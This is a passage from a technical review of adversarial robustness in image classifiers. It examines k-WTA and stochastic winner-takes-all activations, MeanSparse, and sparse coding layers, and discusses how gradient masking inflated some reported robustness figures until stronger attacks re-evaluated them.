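A wider layer thus needs a smaller change to alter its winners. The theorem shows a trend but is not very informative about networks of realistic size. For a CIFAR-10 image with γ = 0.1 and a change that uses the full l-infinity budget of 8/255, the expression comes to more than 100 million units, if the unstated constant is 1. The first layer of the network that Xiao and colleagues used most has about 65,000 units. Because the theorem covers all sufficiently large changes at once, a real layer may change winners much sooner. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues' plots of the network's outputs during an attack show frequent jumps.

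Xiao and colleagues argue that gradients can still train such a network, because changes to the weights affect it differently from changes to the input. In a very wide layer, different training images have almost separate sets of winners, so a small change in the weights alters few of these sets, and the loss averages over many images. Training slowed down when γ was below 0.2, so the team started at 0.2 and lowered γ in small steps.

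They also considered BPDA, an attack that replaces a layer that is hard to differentiate with a smooth function when computing gradients. They knew of no smooth approximation to a k-WTA network. Even if one existed for a single layer, they expected its errors to accumulate over many layers until the gradient was useless.

### The reported gains

Xiao and colleagues tested an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They used 40-step PGD, three other white-box attacks with 20 steps each (including Carlini and Wagner's), and a transfer attack from a different architecture. The table gives accuracy in percent, with γ = 0.1 for k-WTA.

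| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Lowest under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3 | 62.6 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5 | 71.0 | 43.6 |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9 | 73.4 | 50.7 |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7 | 70.6 | 49.8 |
| TRADES | k-WTA | 76.6 | 72.3 | 55.0 |

The k-WTA layer appeared to help with every training method, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three to five points. On MNIST digits, a k-WTA network with ordinary training kept 62.2% accuracy under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with zero for a ReLU network.

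Xiao and colleagues knew that a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a sign of gradient masking. They reported no such sign, even when they computed the transfer examples on an independently trained copy of the same network. But in their transfer tests, examples computed on a k-WTA network were weaker than examples computed on a ReLU network, even when the target was another k-WTA network. An ordinary ReLU network kept 4.8% accuracy against examples from a second ReLU network and 75.5% against examples from a k-WTA network. An ordinarily trained k-WTA network kept 61.2% against examples from a ReLU network and 71.2% against examples from a second k-WTA network. Xiao and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of network have largely separate adversarial examples. A simpler explanation is that PGD had found only poor examples on the k-WTA network.

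### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA as one of their 13 case studies because it is designed to mask gradients. If it had worked, it would have contradicted the common view that gradient masking is a basic flaw in a defense.

Tramèr and colleagues found several gaps in the original tests. Xiao and colleagues had tried no black-box attack that queries the network directly, only transfer attacks. These are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations if their training starts from different random weights. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Xiao and colleagues had also used few steps and no repeated runs in their white-box attacks, and had not plotted accuracy against budget.

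Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved a single image along a random direction and plotted the margin. It stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps to new levels, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus is correct only for that plateau.

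Their final attack estimated an average gradient at each step from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. The perturbations came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the attack budget. The attack took 100 steps, so it used two million perturbed copies per image.

| Accuracy of k-WTA networks on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
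| Xiao and colleagues' attacks | 13.1% | 50.7% |
| Averaged gradients | 0% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues quote the claim for the adversarially trained network as 50.0%.)

### Why averaging works

A loss might be flat except for a rise of 0.01 each time a pixel's brightness passes a multiple of 0.001. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Yet if the attacker raises the brightness by 0.06, the loss rises by 0.6, an average slope of 10. The loss has a clear trend at the scale of the attack budget, but the gradient at a single point doesn't reflect it.

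Averaging over random perturbations recovers this trend. Let L̄(x) be the average of the loss L(x + δ) over normally distributed noise δ with standard deviation σ. If x moves very slightly, only the few noisy copies that lie next to a jump change their level, so L̄ changes smoothly even though L jumps. Its gradient can be calculated from loss values alone:

∇L̄(x) = average of δ · [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] / 2σ²

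Each pair of copies shows whether the loss is higher in direction δ or in the opposite direction, and averaging combines these comparisons into a single direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so the attacker needs many pairs to get a reliable estimate. Averaging 20,000 independent samples makes the random error about 141 times smaller than with one sample.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a black-box attack of this kind, based on differences in the loss, but the formula they printed averages the network's own gradients at the perturbed points. Averaging gradients cancels the peculiarities of individual plateaus but omits the jumps between them, so it would still give zero on the staircase above. On a k-WTA network, the plateaus are sloped, so the average gradient can also carry useful information.

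A k-WTA network must have a trend of this kind to be useful as a classifier. It correctly classifies nearly 90% of unaltered test images, which it never saw in training, so on a coarse scale its output has to follow what the images show. The jumps hide the direction of the decision boundary from an attacker who looks at only one point, but they don't move the boundary farther away.

The jumps also don't stop Square Attack, because it compares the network's outputs before and after a substantial change to the input. This may be why Croce and Hein found that a longer run of Square Attack was stronger than all of AutoAttack on a k-WTA network with a different architecture. RobustBench lists that network at 7.4%, after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one gradient attack. The entry also cites the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues measured on the other network.

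### Why adversarial training got worse

The adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy under the attacks that Xiao and colleagues used. Stronger attacks would probably lower that figure somewhat, but AutoAttack's result on Mądry and colleagues' network shows that adversarially trained ReLU networks don't collapse under them. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA therefore removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

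The cause is the attack that Xiao and colleagues used to generate training examples, PGD with eight steps. On a ReLU network, this attack finds images close to the worst case, so the network learns to handle them. But a k-WTA network's gradients are accurate only within tiny regions, so the same attack produces images far from the worst case. The network therefore learns to resist a weak attack, and it appears robust in the final test because the test uses that same attack.

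Adversarial training could use the averaged attack instead, but computing 20,000 gradients per step would require far too much computation. Tramèr and colleagues note that Athalye and colleagues had already seen another defense weaken adversarial training in this way.

### Winners chosen at random

Local winner-takes-all (LWTA) divides a layer into small blocks, keeps only the strongest unit in each and sets the others to zero. It resembles max-pooling, a standard operation that outputs the largest value in each group and changes continuously with its inputs. LWTA's output also preserves the strongest unit's position, so it jumps when a different unit becomes strongest. If two activations change from (3.01, 3.00) to (3.00, 3.01), the max-pooling output stays at 3.01, but the LWTA output switches from (3.01, 0) to (0, 3.01).

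Xiao and colleagues compared LWTA with k-WTA at the same sparsity. With γ = 0.1 and adversarial training, LWTA reached 46.6% accuracy under attack, between ReLU and k-WTA, but only 71.4% on unaltered images. Since the same attacks had overestimated k-WTA's robust accuracy by 50 points, this result is weak evidence that LWTA helps.

Alexos, Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues developed a version in which chance helps to decide the winner. In *Local Competition and Uncertainty for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2020), they combined LWTA blocks with the Indian buffet process, a statistical model used to infer how many components a network requires. They reported that the networks kept high accuracy under various attacks and sometimes had lower confidence on attacked images, which is desirable. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) argues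 that biological competition is noisy and that this noise may be crucial to robustness. In *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the group added adversarial training with PGD and tested the networks with AutoAttack.

In each block, the network draws the winner at random, with stronger units more likely to win. Suppose the probabilities come from a softmax and a block has two units with activations of 2 and 1. The first wins 73% of the time, giving an output of (2, 0), and the second wins 27% of the time, giving (0, 1). If a small change to the image makes the activations 1.9 and 1.1, the first unit's chance of winning falls to 69%. Individual outputs jump from one draw to the next, but the average output changes smoothly as the image changes, so an attacker can again follow its trend.

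For these blocks, a simple version of EOT, which averages the gradient over many draws, gives the wrong answer. It assumes that the input has no influence on the random draw, as when a defense adds noise from a fixed distribution. Here the input sets the odds. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two activations and p the first unit's chance of winning, so that its average output is p · h₁. The true gradient has two parts:

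∇(p · h₁) = p · ∇h₁ + h₁ · ∇p

If the attacker treats the winner as fixed in each draw and averages the gradients, the result includes only the first part of the gradient. With activations of 2 and 1, the first unit's average output rises by 1.12 per unit increase in h₁ and falls by 0.39 per unit increase in h₂. The simple average gives 0.73 and zero, so it misses the inhibition between the two units. The attacker can restore the missing part by replacing the random choice with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or by estimating the gradient from differences in the loss, as with k-WTA.

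Choosing winners at random also disrupts Square Attack, because a useless change may look helpful on one draw. A high AutoAttack score for a stochastic LWTA network is convincing only if the attacker averaged over the draws and accounted for the changing odds. In April 2026, RobustBench's l-infinity rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 included no such network.

### MeanSparse

The best-known recent threshold defense doesn't replace adversarial training. Amini and colleagues, in *MeanSparse* (2024), began with networks that others had already trained adversarially, and inserted a new operation next to each activation function without retraining. The operation looks at how far an activation a lies from its channel's mean μ:

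output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, otherwise a

With a mean of 1 and a threshold T of 0.2, an activation of 1.15 becomes 1, while an activation of 1.3 stays the same. Amini and colleagues argue that small deviations from the mean contribute little to accuracy but can be exploited by an attacker. Removing them should weaken the perturbation more than the signal.

Inside the threshold, the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. If activations follow a bell curve and T is a fifth of their standard deviation, about 16% of them fall in this zone. Those units provide no information to a standard gradient attack, even when a small change would move them past the threshold. Amini and colleagues addressed this with Square Attack and an adaptive attack of their own.

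Square Attack is considerably weaker than gradient attacks against adversarially trained networks. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, it leaves accuracy more than eight points higher. It therefore would not have revealed gradient masking that inflated a MeanSparse network's accuracy by two points.

RobustBench has since tested the networks with BPDA, using both versions of Auto-PGD. The table compares three networks at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, as listed in April 2026. All figures are accuracies in percent.

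| Network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to add between one and two points. Under BPDA, all three networks did slightly worse than the originals. The comparison is fair to MeanSparse because the original networks lack the operation that BPDA replaces. The ranking uses each network's lowest known accuracy, so the first network in the table ranks second on CIFAR-10, behind the network it was built from. The second network ranks seventh, three places below its original, and the third ranks second on CIFAR-100, just behind its original.

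MeanSparse is much easier to attack with BPDA than k-WTA is. It changes an activation by at most T, so the attacker can ignore it when computing gradients and still get a good approximation. A k-WTA layer sets 90% of its activations to zero, whatever their size, so ignoring it would give a very different network.

### When does a threshold change the function?

A zero gradient is sometimes accurate. Suppose a unit responds only when its drive exceeds 0.5, and an attacker can change the drive by at most r. If the drive is below 0.5 − r, the attacker can't make the unit respond, so the zero gradient is correct. If the drive is between 0.5 − r and 0.5, the gradient is still zero even though the attacker can make the unit respond.

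In the first layer, r is the l-infinity budget times the sum of the filter's absolute weights. If a filter has 27 weights that average 0.1 in absolute value, the sum is 2.7, so r is about 0.085 at a budget of 8/255. To remove the perturbation, a threshold needs a gap in the distribution of drives that is too wide for the attacker to push a unit across. With a threshold of 0.5, the units that matter need drives above 0.585 and all the others need drives below 0.415.

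The same reasoning applies to k-WTA, where the winners stay the same if the weakest winner leads the strongest loser by more than 2r, or 0.17 in this example. But with about 65,000 activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours in the ranking differ by only 0.000015. Such small gaps produce the dense jumps that Xiao and colleagues wanted, so the property that disrupts gradient attacks also makes the set of winners unstable.

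MeanSparse also has no gap if activations cluster smoothly around their mean. Suppose 1,000 activations are spread evenly from 1 below the mean to 1 above it, T = 0.2, and a perturbation raises each activation by 0.01. Without MeanSparse, the changes add up to 10. With it, about 195 activations near the mean don't change, ten cross an edge of the zone and jump by about 0.2 each, and the other 795 still change by 0.01, so the total is again about 10. The perturbation affects fewer units but has about the same total effect, which fits the fact that the gain disappears under BPDA.

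A network can learn to leave a gap between the drives above the threshold and those below it if its training rewards one. The layer by Cekic and colleagues also keeps a fixed share of its activations, but the Hebbian term in its training should produce such a gap. This may explain why, without the term, their network did no better under attack than a standard one.

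## How does a sparse coding layer respond to a perturbed input?

A sparse coding layer also sets weak units to zero with a threshold, but whether a unit falls below the threshold depends on how much of the image the other units already account for. A perturbation changes the layer's output only if it changes the layer's best description of the image using few units. Paiton and colleagues argued from the geometry of this competition between units that attackers would have to make more meaningful changes to the image. In nearly all their tests on small networks, the changes were also larger. Their argument explains the direction of an attack better than its size, and the tests do not establish how much of the gain in robustness came from competition.

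### The objective and the network that minimizes it

For an image s, the layer looks for the list of coefficients a that minimizes

E = ½ ‖s − Φa‖² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|

This is a version of Olshausen and Field's cost, with absolute values as the sparseness penalty. The columns of the dictionary Φ are the atoms φₖ, so Φa is the layer's reconstruction of the image and s − Φa is the remainder. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

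In general, no single pass of filtering and thresholding finds this minimum. In 2008, Rozell and colleagues proposed a family of recurrent networks that approach it step by step, called locally competitive algorithms (LCAs). Each unit has an internal state uₖ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and an output aₖ. In the version that Paiton and colleagues used, the state changes over time according to

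τ · duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙ aₙ − uₖ (sum over all n other than k)

and the output is aₖ = uₖ − λ if uₖ exceeds λ, and 0 otherwise. If every atom has length 1, the parts work as follows:

- The feedforward drive bₖ = φₖ · s measures how well the atom matches the image. An ordinary layer computes the same quantity.
- The inhibition Gₖₙ aₙ comes from each other active unit n. Its strength depends on that unit's output and on the overlap Gₖₙ = φₖ · φₙ, which is 1 for identical atoms and 0 for atoms at right angles.
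- The leak −uₖ pulls the state back towards zero, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the state changes.
- The threshold λ keeps a unit silent until its state is high enough, and then subtracts λ from its output. Silent units inhibit nobody.

Once the states stop changing, every active atom has a match of exactly λ with the remainder, and no silent atom has a match above λ. These are also the conditions for a minimum of E. Raising an active coefficient slightly would reduce the first term by as much as it added to the penalty, and activating a silent atom would reduce the first term by no more than it added to the penalty. E is convex, so any local minimum the network reaches is also a global minimum.

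*WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative with a hard threshold, where an active unit passes on its state without subtracting λ. The output then jumps when a unit becomes active, and the objective is no longer convex. *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm* (Paiton, 2019) includes an experiment by Shainin and colleagues, who let such a network settle, added random noise to the code and let it settle again. The network reached a different code every time, although the image had not changed. The soft threshold avoids the jumps in output, and Paiton and colleagues used it in their adversarial tests.

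### Two units with overlapping atoms

Consider two units whose atoms overlap by 0.8, with drives of 1.0 and 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1. Feedforward thresholding, which has no inhibition, gives outputs of 0.9 and 0.8. In the LCA, both states start at zero and develop as follows.

| Time | Output of unit 1 | Output of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 5τ | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 20τ | 0.72 | 0.23 |
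| Settled | 0.72 | 0.22 |

At first the two outputs rise almost together. Then unit 1, which has the slightly better match, gradually pushes unit 2 down.

At the settled values, unit 1 inhibits unit 2 by 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58, the part of unit 2's drive that atom 1 already explains. Subtracting this part is called "explaining away". It leaves 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32, which the threshold reduces to 0.22. Unit 2 explains only 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.18 of unit 1's drive, so unit 1 settles at 1.0 − 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.72.

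The feedforward code counts the content shared by the two atoms twice. An image built from the atoms with that code's weights, 0.9 and 0.8, would produce drives of 1.54 and 1.52, far above those of the actual input. An image built from the LCA's code would produce drives of 0.9 and 0.8, each below the actual drive by exactly the threshold.

The effect is clearest when the image is atom 1 itself. Unit 2 then has a drive of 0.8 only because its atom resembles atom 1. Feedforward thresholding gives outputs of 0.9 and 0.7, as if both atoms were present. In the LCA, unit 1's output of 0.9 inhibits unit 2 by 0.72. This leaves unit 2 with 0.08, which is below the threshold, so unit 1 outputs 0.9 and unit 2 outputs 0.

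Recordings from monkeys suggest that something similar may happen in V1. When researchers showed the monkeys two small blobs at different places and times, a wave of suppression helped separate their positions. *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities* (2019) interprets this suppression as a form of explaining away.

An LCA settles slowly when its atoms are similar. In the two-unit network, where the overlap is 0.8, the difference between the outputs approaches its final value with a time constant of τ/(1 − 0.8), or 5τ. With an overlap of 0.95 it would be 20τ. A full dictionary contains many such pairs, and according to Kasenbacher and colleagues, an LCA typically needs hundreds of iterations to converge. They trained a second network to predict the settled states, so that the LCA could start close to them. Paiton and colleagues started from the image alone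 and ran 75 to 120 iterations on patches of natural images, depending on the size of the layer. An attacker's gradient has to pass back through all of these iterations.

### How competition bends the response surfaces

Paiton and colleagues start their geometric argument from iso-response surfaces, which are flat in a single layer of ordinary units. Competition between units bends these surfaces, and the direction of the bend matters for their argument.

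When the input equals atom 1, unit 1's output is 0.9 with or without competition. Adding a perturbation of length 0.5 at right angles to atom 1, on the side of atom 2, leaves unit 1's drive at 1.0 but raises unit 2's from 0.8 to 1.1. Without competition, unit 1's output stays at 0.9. With competition, it falls to 0.28 because atom 2 now accounts for most of the image. Bringing it back to 0.9 would require multiplying the atom 1 part of the input by 1.62.

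The surface on which unit 1's output is 0.9 therefore curves away from the origin, which represents a blank input. Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016), in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*, call this exo-origin curvature. They associate the opposite bend, endo-origin curvature, with invariance and tolerance, where a unit keeps responding when its preferred pattern changes. A unit with exo-origin curvature is more selective, since its response drops when the input contains anything that a competitor explains better.

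With two units, the surface bends only on the competitor's side, but a large dictionary has competitors on nearly all sides. Paiton and colleagues trained LCAs on 256-pixel patches of natural images and examined 100 units in each LCA. They mapped each unit's response in 600 flat slices through the space of possible images, half aligned with other units' atoms and half in random directions. The surfaces bent away from the origin in nearly all slices relevant to natural images, and they bent more when the layer had more units per pixel.

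The extra selectivity comes from the competition. Paiton and colleagues compared an LCA with linear units that had the same weights and found that fewer natural patches drove each LCA unit to half its maximum response. Those patches also resembled the unit's atom more closely.

### Where an attack on one unit leads

A unit's output is constant along an iso-response surface, so it changes fastest at right angles to the surface, in the direction of the gradient. For a unit with a pointwise nonlinearity, this direction is always parallel to the unit's weight vector. An attacker who wants to raise the output therefore adds only a small multiple of the weight vector to the image.

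When units compete, the attacker can also raise a unit's response by removing whatever excites its competitors. In the two-unit example with drives of 1.0 and 0.9, the steepest direction for raising unit 1 combines three parts atom 1 with four parts movement away from atom 2's side. Unit 2 becomes inactive after the input has moved a distance of 0.17, and the gradient then points straight along atom 1. The attack therefore makes the image look more like atom 1.

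If the atoms are pen strokes, a perturbation built this way should look like added and erased strokes. Paiton and colleagues therefore predicted that attacks on an LCA network would be more meaningful to a person. They expected a weaker effect if the atoms described the data poorly or if the attack did not depend on raising the activity of particular units. They named deeper classifiers and more complicated images as likely cases.

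Paiton's earlier experiments on handwritten digits gave results in the predicted direction. He attacked single units in an LCA and in a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder used ReLUs and had a 64-unit bottleneck. Attacking it replaced the original digit in its reconstruction with the unit's preferred pattern. In the LCA, the digit remained and the attacked unit's feature became stronger. The autoencoder's units had surfaces that bent both towards and away from the origin, so depth can produce curvature that isn't consistently outward.

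Paiton also attacked whole networks to make them reconstruct a different target image. Over 800 examples, the attacked images for the LCA were closer in direction to the target image than those for a sigmoid autoencoder. Both networks had learned without labels, so unsupervised learning alone does not explain the difference. But these attacks aimed to change the reconstruction, and a classifier may react to other features.

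### The experiment with classifiers

Paiton and colleagues then put a classifier on top of an LCA layer. They trained the LCA on unlabelled images by adjusting its atoms to reduce the reconstruction error, and trained the classifier on the resulting codes. The comparison network had a layer of leaky ReLUs in place of the LCA. Leaky ReLUs shrink negative values instead of removing them. The two networks in each pair had the same number of trainable weights.

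The experiments used MNIST digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs cropped to 28 by 28 pixels. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered test images. Layer counts include the LCA.

| Images | Layers | First-layer units | With LCA | Without LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 768 | 98.45 | 98.40 |
| MNIST | 2 | 1,568 | 98.76 | 98.04 |
| MNIST | 3 | 768 | 98.58 | 98.10 |
| MNIST | 3 | 1,568 | 98.60 | 98.16 |
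| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1,568 | 56 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 3,136 | 59 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 1,568 | 68 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 3,136 | 69 | 70 |

The attack chose a random wrong class for each of 10,000 test images and changed the image step by step until the network assigned that class a confidence of 90%. It could change the image by any amount, as long as pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. Paiton and colleagues then compared the mean squared difference between the original and the altered images.

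If an attack stops at a fixed confidence, its result depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes, a confidence of 90% requires the target's logit to lead by about 2.2. Doubling a network's logits would leave every decision unchanged, but the attack would stop where the original lead was only 1.1. To prevent this, Paiton and colleagues divided each network's logits by a constant, called a temperature. They chose the temperatures so that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same within each pair.

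This removes the most obvious form of rescaling, but the match is only approximate. The networks classify more than 98% of unaltered MNIST images correctly, so the calibration depends almost entirely on confident, correct answers. The stopping rule depends on confidence in a wrong class for an altered image, and two networks that match in their confidence on unaltered images may differ in this.

In all but one case, the attack made larger changes to fool the network with the LCA than the network without it. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with the deeper classifiers, as predicted. On MNIST, a viewer could usually recognize the target class more easily in the images that fooled the LCA network. In one example, an attack turned a 1 into a recognizable 3. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had no clear meaning, and Paiton and colleagues had no way to measure how meaningful any of the perturbations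 were.

The two networks in each pair differed in more than competition. The LCA learned its atoms by reconstructing images, while the comparison network learned its first layer from the class labels. Training also randomly switched off units in the comparison network's first layer (dropout), but not in the LCA. A network with the LCA's atoms and feedforward thresholding would have isolated the effect of competition. Paiton and colleagues used a control with identical weights when they measured selectivity, but not when they attacked the classifiers.

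### Does curvature move the decision boundary?

Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't directly address the size of a perturbation. They believe that curved surfaces constrain the attacker and so force larger changes, but they don't derive this. They also don't examine how the curvature affects where the decision boundary lies. Both gaps matter because the surfaces can curve without changing the boundary.

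Divisive normalization is a counterexample because it bends a unit's surfaces of equal output strongly away from the origin, yet leaves the adversarial examples of a linear classifier with no constant term unchanged. For example, with σ = 1 and two units sharing a pool, a unit with a drive of 3 has an output of 0.95 when its neighbour is silent. If the neighbour's drive rises to 4, the unit needs a drive of 12.4 to produce the same output.

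The two-unit sparse code can behave in the same way. Suppose a classifier picks class 1 if unit 1's output is larger and class 2 if unit 2's is. Competition widens the gap between the outputs from 0.1 to 0.5, but this doesn't make the classification safer. The outputs are equal exactly when the drives are equal, with or without competition, so the decision boundary stays in the same place, and the wider gap shrinks five times as fast when the drives change.

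Competition can still change how the layer responds to a perturbation when it keeps a unit silent. When the input is atom 1, a perturbation of size up to 0.033, at right angles to atom 1 and on atom 2's side, changes neither output in the LCA. With feedforward thresholding, it would raise unit 2's output from 0.70 to as much as 0.72. Whether this difference protects a classifier depends on how far the silent units are below their thresholds and how the classifier weights them.

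Paiton and colleagues also tested the link between curvature and robustness directly, and the result does not support it. Surfaces bend more when a layer has more units per pixel, so wider layers should be more robust, but their classifiers showed no such improvement. The narrower MNIST layer had 768 units for 784 pixels, slightly less than one per pixel, and the widest CIFAR-10 layer had four per pixel. They suspect that their layers were not wide enough, because the curvature differed little between two and four units per pixel and was much stronger at ten, but they did not attack a classifier with ten units per pixel.

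A simpler explanation for the weaker effect with deeper classifiers may be that an ordinary classifier remains fragile wherever its input comes from. Schott and colleagues made this argument in 2018 for a related defense on MNIST. They trained a separate generative model for each digit and chose the class whose model fit the image best, without an ordinary classifier on top. Paiton and colleagues agree that adding such a classifier would introduce adversarial vulnerability, and cite their own results with deeper classifiers as support.

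### Did the attack have good gradients?

Perturbation size is meaningful only if the attack took a reasonably direct route. In the appendix, Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the LCA's repeated updates could have caused gradient masking, and they monitored the gradient values by hand for every network and attack to rule this out. They do not describe how they computed gradients through these updates, for example whether they followed all of them back to the image.

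Some of the evidence suggests that the attack had usable gradients. The attack always reached 90% confidence, usually well before its limit of 500 steps, and the results held for many step sizes. Zero gradients, like those in the saturated networks of Nayebi and Ganguli, would have stopped it completely.

A gradient can have a normal size and still point in a poor direction, as it did when Yue and colleagues left their gap-junction filter out of the calculation. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attack that follows poor directions may still succeed after a detour, and this experiment would count the extra distance as robustness. The problem would not show up in the gradient values alone, but it would show up if they were compared with the measured effect of slightly changing individual pixels.

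Even with correct gradients, the attack did not minimize the size of the perturbation. In Paiton and colleagues' formula, each step moves every pixel up or down by 0.005, depending on the sign of its gradient, so a pixel that barely matters changes as much as one that matters a great deal. The steps are therefore not exactly perpendicular to any iso-response surface, although the geometric argument assumes that they are.

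They repeated the comparison with a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, and the result was nearly the same. For this check, they tested only the two-layer MNIST networks with 768 units. They tried a few fixed settings for the trade-off between perturbation size and attack success instead of searching for the best one, and compared the perturbations when each network first reached 90% confidence. The attack is a useful second test, but it depends on the same gradients through the LCA.

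In his thesis, Paiton suggested that gradient masking might explain the robustness that Sun and colleagues reported in 2018 for a front end based on basis pursuit, another method for finding sparse codes.

In his thesis, Paiton also compared the LCA with learned ISTA (LISTA), a network with a fixed number of layers that learns to imitate the output of sparse coding. He trained LISTA networks with 5, 20 and 50 layers, all of which produced codes about equally close to those of an LCA after 50 iterations. He then trained equal-sized classifiers on the codes and attacked them using 100 images. The LISTA networks resisted the attacks less well than the LCA, and the deeper ones did no better than the shallow one.

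Paiton attributes the result to the LCA's competition, which makes it ignore patterns that don't fit its atoms. That 50 layers of LISTA gave no more protection than five also suggests that a long chain of computations does not defeat the attack by itself. But even after 10,000 steps, the Carlini and Wagner attack reached an average confidence of only 48% on the LCA, compared with 55 or 56% on the LISTA networks. This may be because the LCA was harder to fool or because its gradients guided the attack less well.

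A transfer attack could help tell these explanations apart. LISTA produces codes similar to the LCA's, so it would make a good substitute, and an attacker could compute adversarial images on it without following the LCA's gradients. If those images fooled the LCA with smaller changes than the direct attack needed, that would show that poor gradients had inflated the LCA's apparent robustness. Paiton compared the two networks only under direct attacks.

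## When is a sparse code provably stable, and when is it fragile?

A sparse code is provably stable if its active atoms point in clearly different directions and its silent atoms are well below their thresholds. If active atoms overlap heavily, a small change to the image can cause a much larger change in the code, as researchers have measured on handwritten digits. The same formula accounts for both results. Neither relies on an attack finding good gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort them.

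### Sensitivity while the active atoms stay the same

In a settled LCA, every active atom has a match of exactly λ with the part of the image that the code leaves unexplained. If a perturbation δ is too small to switch any unit on or off, this condition is a set of linear equations, and the active coefficients change by

Δa = (Φ₊ᵀΦ₊)⁻¹ Φ₊ᵀ δ

Φ₊ contains only the active atoms, and the matrix multiplying δ is its pseudo-inverse. The output of a feedforward layer with the same atoms would change by Φ₊ᵀδ. Competition adds the other factor, the inverse of the matrix of overlaps between the active atoms.

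Any part of δ at right angles to all the active atoms has no effect. The rest grows or shrinks depending on its direction. For two active atoms with an overlap of 0.8, as in the earlier two-unit example, a perturbation's length changes by these factors:

| Direction of the perturbation | Feedforward layer | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Along the sum of the atoms | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| Along their difference | 0.45 | 2.24 |

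Competition lowers the sparse code's sensitivity along the sum of the two atoms and raises it along their difference. For an overlap of c, the factors are 1/√(1 + c) and 1/√(1 − c), so the second grows without limit as the atoms become more alike. Similar atoms nearly cancel when subtracted, so even a small change along their difference requires a large increase in one coefficient and an equal decrease in the other.

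The two-unit code settled at 0.72 and 0.22. A perturbation of length 0.05 along the difference between the atoms moves it to 0.80 and 0.14. The feedforward outputs barely change, from 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.92 and 0.78.

How much this matters depends on the classifier that uses the code. If it gives both units the same weight, the two changes cancel and the score stays the same. If it picks the unit with the larger output, the decision boundary stays in the same place, as in the earlier example.

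As long as the same atoms stay active, a linear classifier on the sparse code computes a linear function of the image, and a classifier on those atoms' feedforward outputs could compute the same function with different weights. But the active atoms vary from image to image, and no single set of weights can compensate for the competition in every active set. So if competition changes what the classifier can compute, the change must come from which atoms are active.

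### The encoder gap

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, worked out how large a perturbation must be before it can activate a silent atom. They studied a linear classifier on top of a sparse code, with the atoms and classifier trained together on labelled images. Their encoder solves the Lasso, the same minimization problem that the LCA solves with a soft threshold. The attacker may add any perturbation of l2 length up to ε.

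Their analysis uses two quantities. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute overlap between any two atoms in the dictionary. It is 0 if all the atoms are at right angles and 1 if two of them are identical. The encoder gap describes how far silent atoms are from becoming active. For atom i, the distance to the threshold is

λ − |φᵢ · (s − Φa)|

where s is the image and Φa its reconstruction. This distance is zero for every active atom. Setting aside the k atoms with the smallest distances, the encoder gap τₖ is the smallest distance among the rest.

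Suppose the image is atom 1 from the two-unit example and λ is 0.1. The code is 0.9 and 0, so a tenth of atom 1 remains unexplained. Atom 2's match with this remainder is 0.08, which is 0.02 below λ, so the encoder gap τ₁ is 0.02.

A perturbation can narrow the gap by changing the image and, through it, the reconstruction. Sulam and colleagues proved that the reconstruction changes by at most ε. The image also changes by at most ε, so a silent atom's match with the remainder changes by at most 2ε. If τₖ is greater than 2ε, every atom outside the k set aside stays silent.

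This condition is conservative. In the example, it guarantees that atom 2 stays inactive for perturbations of up to 0.01, but the true limit is 0.033. A geometric argument can replace 2ε with ε. The Lasso's remainder is the point closest to the image in the convex set of vectors whose match with every atom is at most λ, so moving the image by ε moves the remainder by at most ε. In the example, this raises the guarantee to 0.02.

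### From a stable code to a certified answer

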